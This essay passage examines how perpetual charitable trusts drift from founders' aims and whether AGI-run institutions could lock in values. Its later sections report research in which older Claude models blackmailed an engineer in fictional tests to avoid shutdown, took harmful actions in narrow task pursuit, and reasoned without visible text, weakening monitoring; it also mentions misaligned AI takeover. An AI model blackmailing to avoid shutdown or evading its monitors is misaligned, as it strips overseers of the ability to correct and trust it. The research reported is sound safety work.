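The historical evidence is more persuasive than that number. Founders in the Islamic world must have set up many tens of thousands of *waqfs*, charitable endowments meant to be permanent, and very few survive. Greek and Roman donors endowed many temples, hospitals and homes, and Gwern knew of none that still exists. Many Buddhist institutions in India also disappeared. Wealth often put institutions at greater risk by attracting people who wanted to seize it. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before it lost its property there, even though property rights in England were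 otherwise unusually secure.

Gwern also doubted that investors could count on high returns, since the usual averages leave out markets that war or revolution wiped out. With a more cautious 2% annual return and 99% mortality over a century, a dollar invested for that century would have an expected value of 7 cents.

Gwern's case rests partly on drift, citing conservative complaints about the Ford Foundation as one example of endowments going off course. Gwern also argued that people with other aims can easily capture an organisation with a loose charter, but that one with a rigid charter may stick to its purpose after the purpose has become useless.

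Trustees can obey a donor's instructions and still lose much of the money, as happened with the estate of Wellington Burt, a nineteenth-century industrialist. Burt's will kept the bulk of his fortune from his descendants until twenty-one years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. By Gwern's account, there was no scandal or confiscation, but the fortune shrank from the equivalent of about $400 million to about $100 million during almost a century of American economic growth.

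In *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists*, Trammell replied by suggesting that many failed philanthropies may not have been meant to last forever. Gwern answered that temples, monasteries and clan trusts plainly were meant to, and that Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf.

Trammell's better argument is that failures with a shared cause should not be counted as separate trials. Suppose waves of expropriation, such as conquests, arrive at random with a 0.5% chance each year, and each wave destroys every waqf in a region. The chance that any waqf there lasts a thousand years is then about 0.7%. If a single billion-dollar waqf had instead been a billion one-dollar waqfs, they would almost certainly all fail together. An observer who counted them separately would conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion, even though the yearly risk was still 0.5%.

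Gwern objected that the waqfs really were separate, with their own managers and tasks, and that if a billion of them fail, that is evidence about waqfs. Trammell answered that he had never assumed they were separate in this way. He was arguing only that any number of failures is compatible with a fairly low yearly risk if the failures share a cause.

Trammell is right about the statistics. Ten thousand waqfs that fell with one empire are closer to one observation than to ten thousand. But his example shows only that a low rate is possible and gives no reason to think the true rate is low. Gwern's examples of failure also come from several civilisations and many centuries, so they cannot all count as one disaster. Even at Trammell's rate, more than 99% of trusts would be gone after a thousand years. Shared causes also weaken the proposed remedy of splitting a fortune among many trusts, which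 gives little protection if the same government can seize them all. The trusts would have to be in different countries, as MacAskill proposed.

The waqfs may be better evidence of fidelity than of drift. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that waqfs came to own shares of the economy "into the teens and twenties percents" in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and seemed to carry out their missions well enough until expropriation or the First World War ended them. He said he had forgotten the exact figures. If he is right, the law held many of these charities to their purposes for a long time but did not protect them from rulers. Medieval religious orders, by contrast, kept their wealth but drifted from their founders' values. Trammell said that orders that took vows of poverty often owned palaces two hundred years later. Reformers would then found a stricter branch, but the original money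 stayed with the old one.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, tried to put patience into practice. Hoeijmakers's January 2020 proposal described a fund that might stay invested for centuries or millennia and would make grants only when an opportunity was clearly better than further investment. He wanted the fund's objective to be legally fixed and stated in purely moral terms, so that trustees could change their strategy without changing the goal. His first draft committed the fund to doing as much good as possible for all sentient beings, "regardless of where or when they exist". Carefully chosen trustees would guard this objective and pick their successors. The plan combined two of MacAskill's three suggestions and shared the weakness of the first, since an objective this broad gives a court very little to enforce.

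Founders Pledge's report *Investing to Give* (October 2020) estimated a 70% chance that investing for ten years would do more good than giving now, and found that the persistence of funds and values had the least influence on its estimates. A well-designed fund could mostly deal with the risk of drift, for example by being legally required to pay its money out to the charitable sector.

That finding has two limits. First, ten years is a short time for drift. At a rate of 0.5% a year, a fund would have only a 5% chance of drifting in that time. Second, a duty to give to charity stops trustees from keeping the money but does not determine which causes they support. The Ford and Pew trustees gave to charity throughout the years when critics say they abandoned their founders' values.

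The fund opened in November 2021 with $1 million from its first supporters, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Trammell and Hoeijmakers sit on its five-member committee. The fund has stayed small. Founders Pledge hoped in 2024 to reach $10 million within a couple of years, according to its report *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years*, but its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page now shows about $3.25 million.

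The fund makes one token grant a year to stay in practice. The largest so far, in September 2025, was $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. The objective on the fund's page is to "safeguard the future of humanity", which is narrower than the one in Hoeijmakers's draft because it leaves out other sentient beings.

It is too early to judge whether the fund's design resists drift, because its founders still help to run it and it remains a trust inside Founders Pledge. It is due to become independent when it reaches $100 million or, under the 2024 plan, after ten years if it holds at least $10 million. The more immediate challenge has been to the strategy of waiting. Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2024 that some donors were reconsidering it because experts expected advanced AI sooner than before. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*,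 Bouchard (2025) rejects the strategy for reasons unrelated to drift. One argument starts from the idea that poor people who received the money today could invest it in the same index fund themselves.

### When drift is an improvement

All these calculations assume that a fund loses something when it departs from its founder's aims. MacAskill defended long-term funds but doubted this assumption. He thought the later trustees of long-lived foundations often understood better than the founders what was worth doing. The commenter partly agreed, and was happy to give money to people who were wiser, impartial and committed to doing as much good as possible, even if they planned to spend it differently. On this view, a change of programme is harmful only if the new trustees stop caring about everyone's welfare or stop trying to act on it.

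The distinction is hard to apply to real charities. ScotsCare, founded about four hundred years ago, helps poor Scots in London. Trammell pointed out that nobody can now tell whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or was responding to an urgent problem of the day. If the founder was responding to an urgent problem, trustees would follow the founder's values by moving the money to London's neediest people and depart from them by continuing to look for poor Scots. Measuring a historical drift rate would require settling this question for each charity, which is one reason no good figures exist.

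Trammell thinks founders who are completely certain of a simple moral theory should write it into the charter and make it easy for outsiders to sue to enforce it. Founders who are less certain should leave room for later trustees to reconsider, and accept some risk that they will reach bad conclusions.

Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, goes much further and argues that donors should have no such power after death. Lam, a philosopher, asks readers to imagine a law that let people vote in every future election through their wills. Almost everyone would reject it. The dead do not live with the results and cannot learn what has changed. Lam sees no reason why these objections should not apply to wealth too. The law already does not let a business's founder dictate where it must manufacture after the founder's death, yet courts have had to deal with charitable gifts for a whites-only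 park and for student housing reserved for people of Confederate ancestry.

Compound interest adds to Lam's worry, because a trust that keeps growing puts more and more of the economy under the instructions of dead people. He calls the result "the tyranny of the past opulent over the majority". Patient philanthropists hope for a fund that stays faithful to its founder's values for centuries and becomes very rich, which is close to what he fears.

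Some philosophers reply that people can be wronged after death, which would give the living a duty to honour their wishes. Lam rejects posthumous rights and holds that the interests of the living explain whatever we seem to owe the dead. That leaves some room for donor intent, since living donors may give less if they expect courts to ignore their terms. Trustees who share a founder's aims also remain free to pursue them, but Lam objects to a legal system that would force trustees to do so when nobody alive still wants those aims pursued.

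## Whether AI would remove the causes of drift

Every founder discussed so far had to rely on human trustees. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, might let a founder do without them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper for the research group Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

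### How AGI could hold values in place

Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and the successors see things differently, though how much this matters is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

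A founder's written instructions also contain too little information to settle cases the founder never imagined. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies have created. With AGI, a founder could leave behind a mind as well as a text. This might be a *whole-brain emulation*, a digital copy of the founder's brain that thinks as the founder did, or a newly designed AI that had spent a long time asking the founder how to interpret the institution's purpose in awkward cases. When a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

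Computers can store such a mind almost without error. In the simplest method, the institution keeps several copies of the data and, at each point, uses the value that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of damage at a given point, and the failures are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world also protects against local disasters such as earthquakes.

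Even a perfectly preserved founder needs staff, and human staff have goals of their own, such as status. Finnveden and colleagues would replace human staff with AI systems that share the institution's goal. The institution could test these systems in simulated crises and might be able to read their thoughts directly.

The argument is less secure about learning. Error correction stops data from changing by accident, but an AI that acts in the world must also learn new facts. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, what it learns may alter them. The institution could therefore regularly reset its systems to a tested state, and use copies that have learned less to supervise those that have learned more. Before a major decision, it could give several fresh copies the same arguments in different orders and treat disagreement among them as a warning.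 If it still feared drift, it could avoid troublesome arguments, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. The authors are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because it could do so while stagnating completely.

Finnveden and colleagues address what is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They call their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption "solid". They are less certain that designers could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals stable. They think it is more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift in practice, but they admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of it.

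They also expect that, with enough time and effort, people could solve the *alignment problem* of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Lock-in would require solving only an easier version of the problem, since the systems could be no smarter than humans, the methods could be slow and expensive, and the values would only have to be close enough. If people fail to solve even that, they expect misaligned AI to take over rather than a return to ordinary human institutions. Very long stability also requires protection from everyone else, and their argument for that part assumes a *dominant institution*, one with uncontested economic and military power.

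### AI trustees and the four foundations

Finnveden and colleagues discuss states and do not apply their argument to charities, so the comparison that follows is not theirs. Writers have mostly left the link between the history of foundations and AI-run trusts implicit.

An AI trustee with only the Ford Foundation's charter to go on would have had as much discretion as the human trustees had. An AI that questioned Henry and Edsel Ford at length might have got clear answers about whether the foundation should always support the Henry Ford Hospital, or whether it should pay for foreign scholars to visit the United States. But the Fords had given the charity's purpose little thought, and they might have made up some of their answers on the spot. In those cases the AI would have prompted them to form an intent, because they had no earlier one for it to record.

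An AI could also predict Henry Ford's opinions from everything he wrote and did, which would be a more thorough version of Wooster's method. The prediction might show what Ford would have thought of a particular grant, but not whether he wanted his opinion to bind the trustees.

J. Howard Pew did write down his intent, and with a stored copy of his mind the trustees could also have asked how his views had developed. But they would first have had to choose which version of him to ask. A copy from 1957, when he created the Freedom Trust, might have condemned the later environmental grants but approved of some of them after reading thirty years of science and politics. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a test in which the institution gives the less informed copy a faithful summary of the more informed copy's reasoning, and suspects drift if the less informed copy is confident that the reasoning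 breaks a rule it never wanted broken. This gives the earlier self a veto, so a founder who hoped that trustees would learn from experience would need to say in advance which changes of mind to accept.

AI looks most useful for succession. A board that chooses its own successors can shift a foundation's aims a little with each appointment, or quickly, as when Thomas Langfitt replaced nearly all of Pew's staff. AI trustees would not retire, and the foundation could copy them when it needed more. But someone would have to decide who may retrain them or switch them off. If human directors kept that power, a new president could replace the AI as easily as Langfitt replaced the staff. Giving the power to nobody would prevent this, but it would also leave no way to correct an AI that had misunderstood the founder.

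AI trustees also would not have stopped Henry Ford II from giving away the family's majority on the board. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goal they could not change later.

At the Barnes Foundation, AI staff might have saved money, but an AI that strictly obeyed Barnes's limits on investment could have run out of money as his human trustees did. A stored copy of Barnes would have been more useful, because it could have told the trustees which rule to give up first. He might have preferred to sell the country estate, move the paintings or let the foundation close. Trustees who fully shared his aims would also have had more reason to look for other donors before accepting an offer that required moving the paintings.

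The courts would still have made the final decision. Judge Ott could have heard a stored version of Barnes as the best possible witness to the donor's wishes and still approved the move under the doctrine of deviation. Legislatures can also change the rules, as some states did after the Buck case. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that an AGI-based institution could pursue its values "until an external source stops them", and a charity is always subject to courts and legislatures. To be free of them, an AI-run trust would need the power of a dominant institution, or to be based in a state that had locked in laws protecting such trusts.

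A trust beyond the reach of the courts would also lose the legal protection that Beryl Buck's restriction depended on. Several AI trustees might not check one another as Buck's separate trustees did, because copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes. A majority vote can correct random errors but not shared ones, much as one conquest can destroy thousands of seemingly separate waqfs.

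### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within a single lifetime. Software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not affect, as some people imagine.

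*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, answers part of this. Firms and nations last by replacing their members, and AI staff would end that process. The comparison with individual people is also weaker than it looks, because a person, unlike an AI, can't be restored to an earlier state and asked whether their later self has drifted.

Hanson's best example is old software, which can fail even though its code hasn't changed, because the machines and other programs around it have. Barnes's investment rules failed in much the same way. An institution that wants to stay effective must keep updating its AI, and each update could shift the AI's values. The institution could avoid the need for updates by stopping the world from changing, but only if it controlled the world.

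Hanson also doubts that any single power will gain such control. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to this, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of it. This is a serious objection to predictions of worldwide lock-in, but it matters less for a long-lived trust, which needs only a legal system that tolerates it.

MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before committing to any, with international rules to stop one country from dominating the rest. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce this could itself lock in values.

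### How well current AI systems hold trained values

Researchers can train a model to hold certain values and test whether it acts on them in unfamiliar situations, though nobody can yet observe an AI trustee for a century. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from the AI company Anthropic, which trains its Claude models with the help of a written constitution. The constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, describes Claude's values and character in 20,000 words, while the Ford Foundation's charter covered its purposes in a single phrase.

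A long document does not guarantee that a model will act on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct older Claude models' tendency to sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the sample answers also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate audits.

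Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training material that looked less like the tests. Conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and also improved results on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

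The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through a further round of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether later learning erodes earlier values, but it was an easy test because the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction. An AI trustee that spent decades learning to raise money or win lawsuits would face pressures that the experiment did not test.

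In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who had also found that narrow training generalised poorly and who saw signs of shallow values even after better training. Models gave different answers when asked what they believed and when asked what "Claude" believed, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. One older model also misbehaved more often when the test scenario gave the AI a different name.

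Other experiments give some support to founders writing a detailed statement of their values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their values before teaching them how to behave. Two models later given identical training could still adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. A founder's written principles might therefore affect how an AI trustee interprets later examples, and two AI trustees trained on the same approved grants, without the principles behind them, could learn different values.

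In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the AI systems could measure their progress against public benchmarks, and no comparable benchmark exists for a dead founder's intent.

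Behaviour outside the laboratory gives further reason for caution. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving Claude and found that the model tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet. An AI trustee with this fault might treat a real lawsuit as an exercise. Anthropic also found that Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

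Supervisors may also find it harder to notice such problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes reveals less. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. The institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would rely partly on such tools to check that their AI staff had stayed loyal. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that alignment is solvable, which is open to dispute. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

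Most of this research tests whether a model acquires the intended values. It provides much less evidence about whether a model would keep them for a long time. Digital copying preserves whatever values training produced, including unintended ones, so a mistake in training could last as long as a success. The failures of 2026 give a founder good reason not to put a current model in sole charge of a perpetual fund, although they do not refute a claim about what people could eventually build.

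### MacAskill's other routes to lasting influence

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how an AGI could enforce a constitution for a country or the whole world. A dominant power would train the AGI to understand the constitution, make enforcing it the AGI's goal, and put military and police systems under it. It would also use stored copies of the original AGI to check later versions, as Finnveden and colleagues propose. MacAskill compares consulting these copies to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Without a dominant power, a single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that AGI enforced.

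Several of MacAskill's other routes to lock-in would not need AI. Medicine that ended ageing would let powerful people stay in power. Parents or governments might choose the preferences of the next generation, and people might alter their own brains to make their beliefs permanent. A world government would have no foreign rivals to force it to change. If defence became much easier than attack, each country could keep what it already had. But he expects AGI to speed up technology enough to make such things possible within decades, so his forecast still depends on AI. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

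Even if the Fords had lived longer, the Ford Foundation might not have stayed on one course. Henry Ford II came to regret enlarging the board. If he had kept control for another century, the foundation would have followed his changes of mind.

MacAskill also thinks that modest security can grow into permanent control, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is safe for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then for forty. He suggests the American founders may have started something similar. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", and those values could last far longer if the United States leads the development of AGI and builds its new institutions around them.

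The American example shows that a written constitution can influence a country for centuries without AI. How strongly it supports the claim that values can be preserved depends on how much change one allows, and a loose enough standard would also count the Ford Foundation as having kept to its charter.
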